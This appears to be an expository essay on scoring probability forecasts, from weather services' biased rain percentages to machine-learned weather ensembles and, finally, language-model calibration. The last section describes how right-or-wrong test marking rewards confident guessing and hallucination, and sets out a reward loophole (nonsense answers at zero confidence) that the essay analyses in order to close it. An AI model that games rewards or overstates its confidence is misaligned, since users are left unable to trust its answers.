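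Both explanations come from Bruce Rose. The conference version of Bickel and Kim's paper credits the software explanation to correspondence with him in December 2007, and he is also Silver's witness for the commercial motive. Rose had left the company by 2012, according to Silver's magazine article, as quoted in *The weatherman is not a moron* (2012) on Judith Curry's blog. He need not have contradicted himself, since a company can acquire a bias from its software and then see little reason to remove it if it reduces viewers' complaints. On the evidence, the software better explains the pattern of the errors, and the commercial motive helps explain why the company tolerated them. Silver's stronger claim, that the company chose the numbers deliberately, rests mainly on what Rose told him.

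A later and much larger comparison is also evidence against a lasting policy of exaggerating rain. Bickel and colleagues collected almost 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010 for the National Weather Service, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather, a company that supplies forecasts to media and other businesses. The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts for the warm season were 0.6 percentage points too high on average, down from 6.4 in the first study. Over all nine forecast days, its average forecast was about a point too low in both seasons. CustomWeather's forecasts were too low at every range, by as much as 6.4 points for the next day in summer.

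In these years, neither company's forecasts fit Silver's description of most commercial forecasts as biased toward rain. But the comparison left out same-day forecasts, where the earlier bias had been largest in most months, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. For example, when The Weather Channel forecast a 70% chance of rain for the next day in the warm season, it rained 84% of the time.

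### Nobody wants to hear 50%

The Weather Channel's treatment of 50% is a much better example of a forecast shaped for its audience. Bickel and colleagues report that the company deliberately avoided the number because it believed people would think the forecaster didn't know. But where it rains on about 22% of days, a 50% forecast means that rain is more than twice as likely as usual. Marginal Revolution's *What's the chance of rain?* (2012) quotes Silver as saying that commercial forecasters flip a coin and move 50% up to 60% or down to 40%.

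The counts from the first study fit the policy but not the coin:

| Days ahead | Forecasts of 40% | Forecasts of 50% | Forecasts of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 799 | 909 | 602 |
| 3 | 1,486 | 231 | 720 |
| 8 | 1,255 | 95 | 4,082 |
| 9 | 1,348 | 105 | 2,306 |

Forecasters used 50% freely in same-day forecasts but seldom at longer ranges. At eight days, the website showed 60% more than three times as often as 40%, an imbalance that choosing between the two at random would not have produced.

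The rule against 50% made the nine-day forecasts worse, but they were already much too bold. Moving a justified 50% to 60% adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score, but at nine days the original 50% would not have been justified either. Rain followed between 12% and 32% of the time, whatever the website's forecast. If it followed the 60% forecasts 32% of the time, changing them all to 50% would have improved the nine-day Brier score by about 0.007, half the improvement needed to match climatology. Changing them to 32% would have improved it by 0.011.

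People had little to do with this, because The Weather Channel's forecasters rarely intervened more than six days ahead. The long-range numbers came from the company's computer guidance, and the skill scores for 2008–2010 drop when it takes over:

| Days ahead | Weather Channel, cool season | Weather Channel, warm season | CustomWeather, cool season | CustomWeather, warm season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
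| 1 | 42.0% | 33.0% | 43.8% | 31.2% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 19.9% | 34.5% | 25.5% |
| 6 | 11.7% | 10.2% | 15.4% | 12.8% |
| 7 | 5.6% | 3.8% | −9.9% | −8.6% |
| 8 | −4.1% | −9.3% | −12.4% | −10.2% |
| 9 | −8.0% | −14.7% | −17.1% | −13.2% |

CustomWeather forecast rain for 24-hour periods and The Weather Channel for 12-hour periods, so their scores are not strictly comparable. Both did worse than climatology when forecasting eight and nine days ahead. CustomWeather's founder told the researchers that its longer-range forecasts relied on coarse data with no usable rain probabilities, so the company had to derive probabilities from predicted rainfall totals.

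The Weather Channel's forecasts were also less skillful than the National Weather Service's over the three days that both predicted, even though the company could have copied the agency's numbers for free. In the Northeast, where their forecasts covered the same hours, next-day skill in the cool season was 49.7% for the agency and 44.1% for the company.

The audience's influence is easier to see in the decision to publish forecasts for the eighth and ninth days at all. When a Boston television station cut its outlook from five days to four, viewers called to ask about the missing day, and the station restored it. NextTV's *Is Your Weatherman Off the Mark?*, from about 2007, reports this and quotes a chief meteorologist in Miami on the "immense pressure from management" to weigh accuracy against what a station can promote. Raymond Ban, an executive at The Weather Channel, admitted that the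 industry was "pretending to know things that we don't know." Under such pressure, a company can publish a worthless forecast for the ninth day even if no one alters the percentages.

### Television forecasts that were too dry

Local television forecasts should also show the effect of fear of missed rain if that fear drove commercial forecasting in general. For *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997) recorded the forecasts of three television stations, a newspaper and the National Weather Service in Oklahoma City from January 1994 to March 1995. Only two of the media sources gave rain probabilities for all seven days ahead. Others used a cloud with raindrops, or phrases such as "kind of crummy", which no one could score.

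Both sources that gave percentages were biased toward dry weather. They gave a 0% chance of rain more than half the time, and it rained after about 12% of those forecasts. For the seventh day, it rained after 20% of them, close to the usual frequency of rain. One source's 0% forecasts for that day were followed by rain slightly more often than its 20% forecasts, after which it rained 18.8% of the time. The two sources' seventh-day forecasts scored 15% and 7% worse than climatology.

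Under the formula above, forecasters who believe the chance of rain is 12% would say 0% only if they did not mind missing rain at all. More probably, they saw no sign of rain a week ahead and wrote 0%, when the honest forecast without any information is the climatological frequency of rain. Brooks and colleagues suggest that the forecasters had not verified their own forecasts, or thought the public wanted something other than accuracy. They consider it plausible that some cared more about ratings than accuracy, but had no evidence of anyone's motives.

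Another study began when Stefanie Eggleston, a fifth-grader in northwest Missouri, had to monitor the weather for a week for school. The World's *Bad weather* (2013) describes how she and her father, J., then recorded the 10 p.m. newscasts of all the local networks for seven months. Silver reports that in their results, when a Kansas City forecaster gave a 100% chance of rain, it stayed dry about a third of the time. These forecasts overstated the chance of rain, but a forecaster who only wanted protection from complaints could have stopped at 90%, so saying 100% looks more like a wish to sound certain.

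The Oklahoma and Missouri stations erred in opposite directions, and both used the extremes of the probability scale without good reason. A preference for definite forecasts explains both patterns better than a fear of failing to predict rain does, and it also fits The Weather Channel's avoidance of 50%. But two small studies from two cities can't establish how television forecasters behaved nationally.

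Occasionally the audience checked the forecasts itself. NextTV reports that restaurant owners in Providence, Rhode Island, compared local TV stations' snow forecasts with the snow that fell. They had to compile these figures themselves, whereas a weather service's stations received theirs every month from regional headquarters. The owners took the figures to the station managers, along with an estimate that the local economy lost $10–20 million on some days because of exaggerated forecasts. Their organizer says that the forecasts then became more realistic.

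### Does the public's confusion justify it?

Forecasters who shade their numbers can argue that people misread the honest ones. Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, looked for the source of the confusion. In May 1979 they gave a questionnaire to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students. It asked separately what event a rain forecast refers to and what the percentage means:

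| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| What event does a 30% forecast refer to? | 39% |
| What event does "precipitation is likely" refer to? | 28% |
| What does 20% mean? | 65% |
| What does 80% mean? | 90% |

Most people understood the numbers. Many of those who got the 20% question wrong chose "exactly" two times in ten, which is nearly right. But many misunderstood the event being forecast. In the 30% question, 56% chose rain somewhere in the forecast area instead of rain at one particular point. Replacing the percentage with words did not help, and two-thirds of the respondents said they would find a percentage more useful. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but about 235 people in four other places gave broadly similar answers to earlier versions of the questionnaire.

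Shading the probability is a poor way to correct a misunderstanding about the event. Someone who takes a 30% chance of rain to mean rain anywhere in the county will underestimate the chance at home, so a forecaster might want to publish the higher probability of rain somewhere in the county. On a day of scattered thunderstorms that probability can be close to 100%, which would badly mislead people who had read the forecast correctly. Adding a few words to explain what place the probability applies to is much safer.

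Other misreadings should have the opposite effect. Many people take a 20% chance of rain to mean that it will certainly rain, but over only a fifth of the area or for a fifth of the time. University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) describes research by the psychologist Susan Joslyn and colleagues, which found that only about half the population knows what such a forecast means. Someone who thinks 20% means certain rain already has more reason to carry an umbrella than the forecast justifies, and a higher number would give them even more.

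Exaggeration also harms people who understand the forecast. Suppose rain would cost a painter $1,000 and covering the work costs $100, so covering it pays whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. If the forecast says 20% when the real chance is 5.5%, the painter spends $100 to avoid an average loss of $55. A regular user of the forecast might learn to read 20% as 5%, but would also have to learn that 40% still means 40%.

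The Eugene questionnaire shows why forecasters are still tempted to shade their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues asked people to imagine that it was raining by noon and to rate possible forecasts from that morning. People gave better ratings to forecasts with higher probabilities of rain. That is reasonable, and the Brier score would rank the forecasts the same way. But if an audience judged forecasters only on wet days, a forecaster would get the best ratings by forecasting 100% every morning. The questionnaire had no matching question about a dry day, so it can't show how much less people mind a false alarm than rain they weren't warned about.

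Some businesses say false alarms lose them money. The Texas Rangers baseball team told NextTV that a forecast of downpours had cost it $250,000 in tickets and concessions when only a single shower fell. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Should Venues Push Back on "Misleading" Weather Forecasts?*, reports that British visitor attractions blame the Met Office's simple weather icons for losses of hundreds of thousands of pounds a year. A month later, The Irish Times' *Person caught in downpour while cutting the grass among complaints to Met Éireann* (2026) described a complaint to the Irish weather service about heavy rain after it had forecast a chance of less than 5%. Raising low percentages might have satisfied the person who complained, but it would have kept more visitors away from the attractions.

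The Irish forecast may have been correct. Among 100,000 people who plan an afternoon outdoors around forecasts that correctly give a 4% chance of rain, about 4,000 will get wet.

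## When the forecaster is a computer fitted to the score

Human forecasters can ignore the score that grades them, but a score directly shapes the forecasts of a computer program fitted to it. During training, the program makes forecasts for past dates. A procedure scores them against the weather that followed and adjusts the program's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. This is repeated hundreds of thousands of times. If a flaw in the score favors wrong forecasts, the program will end up making them, even if nobody knew about the flaw.

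Model output statistics (MOS) was an early example of a computer forecaster fitted to the score, since its regression minimized the Brier score on past data. Researchers now train entire weather models, including some that produce ensembles, to optimize a score.

### From model runs to a percentage

The simplest way to get a probability from an ensemble is to count the members, or individual model runs, that predict an event. If 5 of 15 members produce more than 5 mm of rain, the raw probability is one-third. The Met Office's first real-time monthly ensemble, in September 1985, had only seven members. James Murphy recalls that four of them developed one pressure pattern over the Pacific and North America and three developed another, which gives raw probabilities of 57% and 43%.

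Counting the ensemble members that predict an event gives a reliable probability if the real weather behaves like one more member. It usually doesn't, because the members share a model and its errors. If the model makes valleys too warm, it does so in every run. The members' forecasts are then closer to one another than to the actual weather, and the raw percentages are too close to 0 or 100.

Wilson, in *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, describes a simple check that ranks each observation among the ensemble's members. With 50 members there are 51 possible ranks, and the observation should take each of them about equally often. For example, it should be warmer than every member in only about one in 51 forecasts. Another check divides the ensemble's spread by its typical error, and the ratio should be about 1. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models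 outperform numerical weather prediction models*, calculated this ratio for 2022 temperature forecasts over land from the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It was only 0.65 to 0.7 for the shortest forecasts and about 0.88 at five days. Observed temperatures were also above all the members far more often than below them.

Past forecasts can correct these errors. Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker, in *Probabilistic Forecast Calibration Using ECMWF and GFS Ensemble Reforecasts. Part II*, used a 2005 version of ECMWF's model that had been rerun for autumn dates from 1982 to 2001. They related the rain that fell to the ensemble's mean m and spread s, and calculated the probability of exceeding a given amount as

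$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\,m^{1/4}+c\,s^{1/4})}}$$

Unlike the straight-line equations of early MOS, this formula can't produce a probability below 0% or above 100%.

The raw rain probabilities had little skill or were worse than climatology. Correction made them much better calibrated and moderately skillful. A corrected American model from 1998 beat the newer, uncorrected European model. For light rain, correcting with the previous 30 days of forecasts worked nearly as well as using the 20-year set. Correcting forecasts of heavy rain required the long record, because a single month seldom contains enough heavy rain.

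### The Brier score at every threshold

The Brier score needs a yes-or-no event, but a temperature forecast covers a whole range of values. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which meteorologists now use for such forecasts, avoids choosing one event. For every temperature z, it takes the event "the temperature will be z or lower", works out the Brier score for that event, and adds up the results:

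$$\text{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1[y\le z]\big)^2\,dz$$

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of z or lower, y is the observed temperature, and the last term is 1 if y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. Suppose four members predict 18, 20, 21 and 25°C, and the temperature turns out to be 22°C:

| Threshold z | Forecast probability of z or lower | Outcome | Squared difference | Width | Contribution |
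|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20° | 25% | 0 | 0.0625 | 2° | 0.125 |
| 20–21° | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 1° | 0.25 |
| 21–22° | 75% | 0 | 0.5625 | 1° | 0.5625 |
| 22–25° | 75% | 1 | 0.0625 | 3° | 0.1875 |

The total is 1.125°C, and a lower score is better. If the forecast is a single temperature, the CRPS is the absolute error. The CRPS is proper because the Brier score is proper at each threshold.

A shortcut for computing an ensemble's CRPS is to take the members' average distance from the observation and subtract half the average distance between members, counting each member's zero distance from itself. In the example, that is 2.5 − 1.375 = 1.125. Without the second term, which rewards spread, the best ensemble would have every member at the same temperature.

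### Why small ensembles need a fair score

In *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, Ferro shows that the usual scores favor overconfident ensembles. Suppose an event has a 25% chance of happening and the ensemble has one member. If that member also has a 25% chance of producing the event, its average Brier score is 0.375. A member that never produces the event averages 0.25, which is a better score, although it misrepresents the weather.

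The cause is the luck of the draw. If the true chance is q, and each of m independent members produces the event with probability p, the expected Brier score of the raw percentage is

$$q(1-q)+(p-q)^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{m}$$

The first two terms are the same as for a human forecaster. The third is a penalty for random variation among the members, and it shrinks as p moves toward 0 or 1. The best p is therefore more extreme than the true probability. For an event with a 25% chance, the best p is 0% with two members, 17% with four and 21% with eight.

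The CRPS has the same defect. For a bell-shaped temperature distribution, Ferro calculates that an ensemble gets its best expected score when its members are drawn from a distribution that is too narrow:

| Members | Best spread, as a share of the true spread |
|---|---|
| 2 | 38% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 8 | 79% |

A "fair" CRPS removes the bias by averaging distances only over pairs of different members. In the four-member example, this raises the credit for spread from 1.375 to 1.833 and lowers the score to 0.667. When Ferro rescored two seasonal rain forecasts, the adjustment changed their scores by only about 5% and left their ranking the same.

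The adjustment matters much more in training, where limited computing power often restricts researchers to two members at a time. With two members, the ordinary CRPS would train the model to produce less than half the right spread.

When one of two ensemble members matches the observation exactly, the fair score is zero wherever the other member lies, so training on this score would not correct even an absurd value. To avoid this, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (*AIFS-CRPS*, 2024) trained ECMWF's model on an "almost fair" mixture of 95% fair CRPS and 5% ordinary CRPS.

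### Why squared error blurs a storm

The first machine-learned weather models gave a single forecast, and researchers usually trained them to minimize the mean squared error. Suppose a storm will drop 30 mm of rain on either town A or town B, with equal probability, and leave the other dry:

| Forecast for A and B | Squared error if A is hit | Squared error if B is hit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
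| 30 mm and 0 mm | 0 | 1,800 | 900 |
| 0 mm and 0 mm | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 15 mm and 15 mm | 450 | 450 | 450 |

A forecast that puts the storm over the wrong town is penalized twice, once for missing the rain that fell and once for predicting rain that didn't. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. With two possible towns, forecasting the storm over one of them scores no better on average than forecasting no storm, and with three it would score worse. The forecast with the best average score predicts 15 mm for each of the two towns, although neither will get that amount.

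Lang and Alexe's team compared maps from an ECMWF model trained this way with maps from the physics-based model. The trained model's maps lost fine detail between the first and tenth days of the forecast because, as in the storm example, a storm has more possible positions the further ahead the model forecasts.

The trained model's output is an estimate of the mean of the possible outcomes, which is the forecast that minimizes squared error. Its blurring is therefore closer to an honest forecaster's move toward climatology than to hedging. A human forecaster who was sure that one town would be drenched but wrote 15 mm for both would be hedging, whereas the model has no sharper forecast than the one it outputs.

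The Brier score also relies on squared error, which rewards forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes. If rain counts as 1 and dry weather as 0, that mean is the probability of rain, which is what a user needs. The mean rainfall in millimeters is less useful because it leaves out the range of possible amounts. It is a mistake to read a map of means as a picture of weather that could happen.

### Models trained to give a range

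Researchers solved the blurring by training models to produce ensembles of distinct, possible outcomes. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, starts each forecast step with random noise and refines it in several passes. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023) reported in *GenCast* that the model beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and forecast range.

AIFS-CRPS, which ECMWF described in December 2024, needs only one pass per step. Random numbers in the model make each member different, and the CRPS compares the members with the weather that followed. For most upper-air variables, its errors were 5–20% smaller than those of the physics-based ensemble. Its members also stayed sharp to the end of the forecast.

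ECMWF began running this model operationally, as AIFS ENS, on July 1, 2025. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) reports improvements of up to 25% over the physics-based ensemble. Forecasts of temperature near the ground were better at every range, and forecasts of rainfall were better for the first half of the 15-day period, but forecasts of wind near the ground were worse when checked against weather stations. The center's annual review, *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier), puts the typical reduction in error at 5–15% several days ahead. For rain it was about 10%, which amounts to between half a day and a day of extra warning.

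Google DeepMind also switched to the CRPS. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained GenCast's successor, WeatherNext 2, on the fair CRPS with two members. It beat GenCast on 99.9% of the combinations of variable and forecast range they tested, by 6.5% on average, and ran eight times faster. Its forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks three days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's two days ahead.

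### What the training score left out

The CRPS in these models is calculated separately for each place, so it doesn't measure whether the forecast captures how rain in one place relates to rain in another. Suppose towns A and B each have a 50% chance of rain. The chance of rain in at least one of them is 50% if they always get wet together, but 100% if exactly one gets wet each time. An ensemble could predict the wrong pattern and still get the same score at both towns.

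The St. Louis forecasters had this trouble when they went from single rain gauges to the surrounding area. WeatherNext 2 did better than its training score required. When Alet and colleagues scored averages over areas from 120 to 3,828 km wide, it beat GenCast by 8.7%, although GenCast's training had covered whole maps. They suspect WeatherNext 2's design is the reason. At each step, only 32 random numbers produce all the differences between two ensemble members across 87 million output values, so the model can hardly vary the forecast for one town without varying it for neighboring towns.

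Despite this design, some WeatherNext 2 humidity maps show a faint honeycomb pattern that follows the mesh on which the model does its calculations. ECMWF's model instead produced too much fine detail in fields that should be smooth. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, found the cause with a test in which both the forecasts and the "weather" were sine waves with random starting points. When they varied the wavelength of the forecasts, the CRPS stayed the same, because at any single point a long wave and a short wave take the same range of values.

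Their remedy was to split each map into a smoothed version and the remaining detail, and to score the two separately. The retrained model's maps looked more like real weather, but its ordinary scores were practically identical to before, so those scores alone gave no reason to change the model. ECMWF says the version of AIFS ENS that went into operation on May 12, 2026 is trained this way. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield later compared a dozen training scores in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) and found that every method that took account of scale made the maps more realistic.

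The weights in a training score matter too. In the high-resolution AIFS-CRPS, an error at a pressure of 100 hPa, roughly 16 km up, counted a tenth as much as one near the ground. Forecasts at that height were often worse than those of the physics-based model, and the developers blame the weighting.

Other weaknesses are harder to trace to the score. The first operational version forecast tiny amounts of rain over deserts, usually less than 0.1 mm in six hours. ECMWF's machine-learned models predict the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately than the physics-based model but make the storms too weak. When Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm of rain in a day on the southern Alps in April 2025, both ensembles predicted too little, and AIFS ENS was further off. Lang and Magnusson think its coarser grid, about 30 km against 9 km, was partly responsible.

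### Record-breaking weather

Extremes are where blurring should do the most harm, and a study by Zhang and colleagues in 2026 concluded that machine-learned models were worse than physics-based ones at forecasting record heat, cold and wind. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found that the conclusion depended on the score. They compared three machine-learned models with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, using single forecasts up to ten days ahead in 2022. For heat records, the results were:

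| Model | Records missed | False alarm ratio | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

The physics-based model usually scores better if the evaluation includes only occasions when a record was broken, as Zhang's did. That method ignores false alarms, so it favors whichever forecaster predicts records most often. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

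Biegert and colleagues also used a score that counts false alarms, and the machine-learned models then did better at longer ranges. But that score can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, which would make little sense for a dangerous heatwave. When the researchers separated calibration from information, they found that all four models' forecasts were about equally informative about coming records, though Pangu-Weather's were somewhat less so. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrected each model's calibration before comparing them, and found that GraphCast and FuXi, another machine-learned model, were the most informative in most settings.

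Comparing ensembles avoids much of this difficulty, because every system then gives the same kind of forecast. Wessel and colleagues did so for heat over land in 2022. They included a corrected version of the physics-based ensemble, which replaces the members with a bell curve fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The first three columns are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers ranges from half a day to five days:

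| Ensemble | CRPS gain over raw physics | Brier score gain for records | Records observed per record forecast | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | – | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast, operational version | 17% | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

Training on the CRPS did not make WeatherNext 2 forecast extremes too rarely. It forecast almost exactly as many heat records as occurred, while the raw physics-based ensemble forecast too few. The last column is weaker evidence because it again covers only occasions when a record was broken. The corrected ensemble scores as well there as the machine-learned ensembles, partly because it forecasts far too many records.

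A trained model also depends on what its developers count as the truth. Weather models start from an analysis, an estimate of the weather everywhere that combines observations with a model. Wessel and colleagues compared two of ECMWF's analyses for 2022. One contained about 623,000 heat records and the other about 796,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. The operational machine-learned models had been fine-tuned on the second analysis, and they clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against it. When scored against the first, they lost most of their advantage and sometimes did worse than the ensemble. An older version of GenCast, trained on the first analysis, showed the opposite pattern.

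Thermometer readings are a more independent test. At 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 still beat the physics-based ensemble on heat records, but its gain three days ahead was 10% instead of 24%. Twelve hours further ahead, when it was daytime over most of the land, the gain was 19%. The advantage is therefore real, but probably smaller than the first comparison suggested. The study also covers only one variable in one year, and ECMWF has since improved its physics-based ensemble. Haiden and Chevallier report that an upgrade in November 2024 reduced the number of large errors in temperature and wind near the ground by about 10% in the northern extratropics.

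## What the record suggests for scoring AI systems' uncertainty

Language models can attach a probability to almost any answer. To get this probability, researchers can ask the model for a percentage along with its answer, ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer, or look up the probability the model assigned to each word of the answer. They then score the probability against whether the answer was right, just as a rain forecast is scored against whether it rained. An answer given with 80% confidence has a Brier score of 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

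The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers by confidence, often into ten groups, and find the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that gives 90% confidence for every answer and is right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error of 20 percentage points.

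Many tests of language models don't require the model to state its confidence. They measure the percentage of answers that are right, and by that same measure Finley's tornado forecasts scored worse than always forecasting "no tornado".

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 test questions and a 20% chance on each of another 40. It can answer everything, or answer the first 60 and reply "I don't know" to the rest. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing.

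| Points lost for a wrong answer | Average total if it answers all 100 | Average total if it answers only 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 57 |
| 1 | 30 | 54 |
| 3 | −40 | 48 |

With no penalty, guessing on the hard questions adds eight points and 32 false statements. If a wrong answer loses k points, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − k(1 − p) on average. This is higher than the score for "I don't know" when p is above k/(1 + k). To set a confidence threshold of t, a test designer should therefore deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%.

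In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech blame right-or-wrong marking for much of the problem of hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. They asked a leading open model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Their argument starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Strangers' birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of them wrong after this stage. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, but developers want good test results, and a model that always guesses will outscore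 an otherwise identical model that gives that answer. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could still rate it below an answer with minor falsehoods.

Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to change their marking, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the others. They would also state the threshold and the penalty in the instructions. If the penalty is secret, a cautious model does best under some penalties and a bold one under others. If the penalty is known, one model can do best at every threshold by answering only when its chance of being right is high enough. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

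Other researchers put more weight on different causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents two rival accounts. One is a 2024 proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible question. The proof counts any response other than the correct answer as a hallucination, even "I don't know," so it does not conflict with the case for changing how tests are scored. The more serious rival is that developers also train models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that tests reward guessing but adds that training on ratings can reward confidence whether or not the answer is right. Changing the scoring of tests would leave that reward in place, just as the Brier score did not stop forecasters from shading their percentages for the public.

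Some tests have begun to penalize wrong answers. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a test of AI on research mathematics, introduced negative marks so that giving no answer would score higher than giving a wrong one. The best system solved nine of the ten problems. Despite the penalty, the only open-weight system submitted solutions that all had major errors. A penalty can help only if a system can tell its good proofs from its bad ones and adjusts to the scoring.

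A measure that counts only false answers has the opposite weakness, because a model can get a perfect score by never answering. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Google's model had the lowest rate on one such measure among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. That minimum excludes models that seldom answer.

### Training with a Brier-type reward

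Penalizing wrong answers still requires someone to choose a confidence threshold for answering. Scoring a stated probability avoids this, as it did when weather services replaced "rain" and "no rain" with percentages. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score to train a language model to state its confidence.

The standard method, reinforcement learning, has the model write out its reasoning and an answer. A program then gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes the kinds of output that earned more reward more likely. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that this reward measures accuracy and is not a proper scoring rule, so the resulting model is likely to be overconfident. Damani and colleagues had the model give a confidence q as well, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

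$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

The reward needs the first c because a model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. Under the Brier penalty alone, it could answer every chemistry question with "Paris", give 0% confidence and get a perfect score. With the extra term, an answer that has a chance p of being right and an honest confidence earns

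$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

on average, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score doesn't combine with c in the same way. If it replaced the Brier penalty, an honest answer with a 30% chance would average −0.31, while deliberate nonsense at 0% confidence would earn 0. Nonsense would pay whenever the best answer had less than about a 65% chance.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information to be sure of its answer. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, including trivia, school mathematics and graduate-level science. For comparison, they trained another model with the right-or-wrong reward alone. They also tested a version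 of that comparison model that took its confidence from a separate model, trained only to judge whether answers were right.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate judge | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points |
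| Brier-type reward | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The model with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong on 37% of the original task and 46% of the new tasks, and its calibration errors were also 37% and 46%. Giving almost 100% confidence every time would produce these matching figures. Its calibration error on the original task was still lower than before training, because more of its confident answers were now right. On the new tasks, its accuracy barely changed and its calibration got worse. This supports Kalai and colleagues' argument, but the model was already badly overconfident before this training, so the reward can't be the only cause.

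The Brier-type reward made the model's confidence much more accurate with almost no loss of right answers. The researchers tested whether the reward helped only by making the model analyze its uncertainty in writing. Telling the right-or-wrong model to write the same kind of analysis reduced its calibration error on the original task only from 37 points to 34. Telling the Brier-trained model to skip the analysis raised its error from 3 points to 9. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward. The weather record has no comparable experiment.

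Calibration only partly carried over to new tasks. An error of 21 points is less than half the error under the ordinary reward, but still large. The model's confidences in competing answers to the same question also sometimes added up to more than 100%. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the Brier-type reward reduced the calibration error on new tasks from 49 points to 25. The error fell to 18 in a version that first learned from 500 worked examples, but its accuracy on the new tasks was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% under the ordinary reward.

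Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer offer a reason for the poor transfer in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* (2026). They trained ten models to predict whether they would answer factual multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence followed their accuracy. On other subjects, it followed how consistently they chose the same answer, so a model that repeated the same mistake every time would be very confident in it. A forecaster with good rain percentages can also do badly at a new task, as the St. Louis forecasters did with areas. But the models' failure is harder to notice because they answer questions on every subject in the same format.

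### Resolution beside calibration

A model can have a calibration error close to zero and still give confidence scores that aren't useful. A model that is right on 62% of questions and gives 62% confidence every time is as well calibrated as Boyd, but its scores don't help users decide which answers to check.

AI researchers often measure the missing quality with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. On their original task, Damani and colleagues found:

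| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage from the right-or-wrong model | 37 points | 0.50 |
| Probability of the words in that model's answer | 36 points | 0.72 |
| Percentage from the Brier-trained model | 3 points | 0.69 |

The word probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the Brier-trained model did. They were far too high because the model had usually settled on an answer in its reasoning before writing it down. But like Cole's forecasts of 0% and 100%, they contained information that a user with a record of past results could recover. Someone who looked only at calibration would reject them just as they would the percentages in the first row, which contained no such information.

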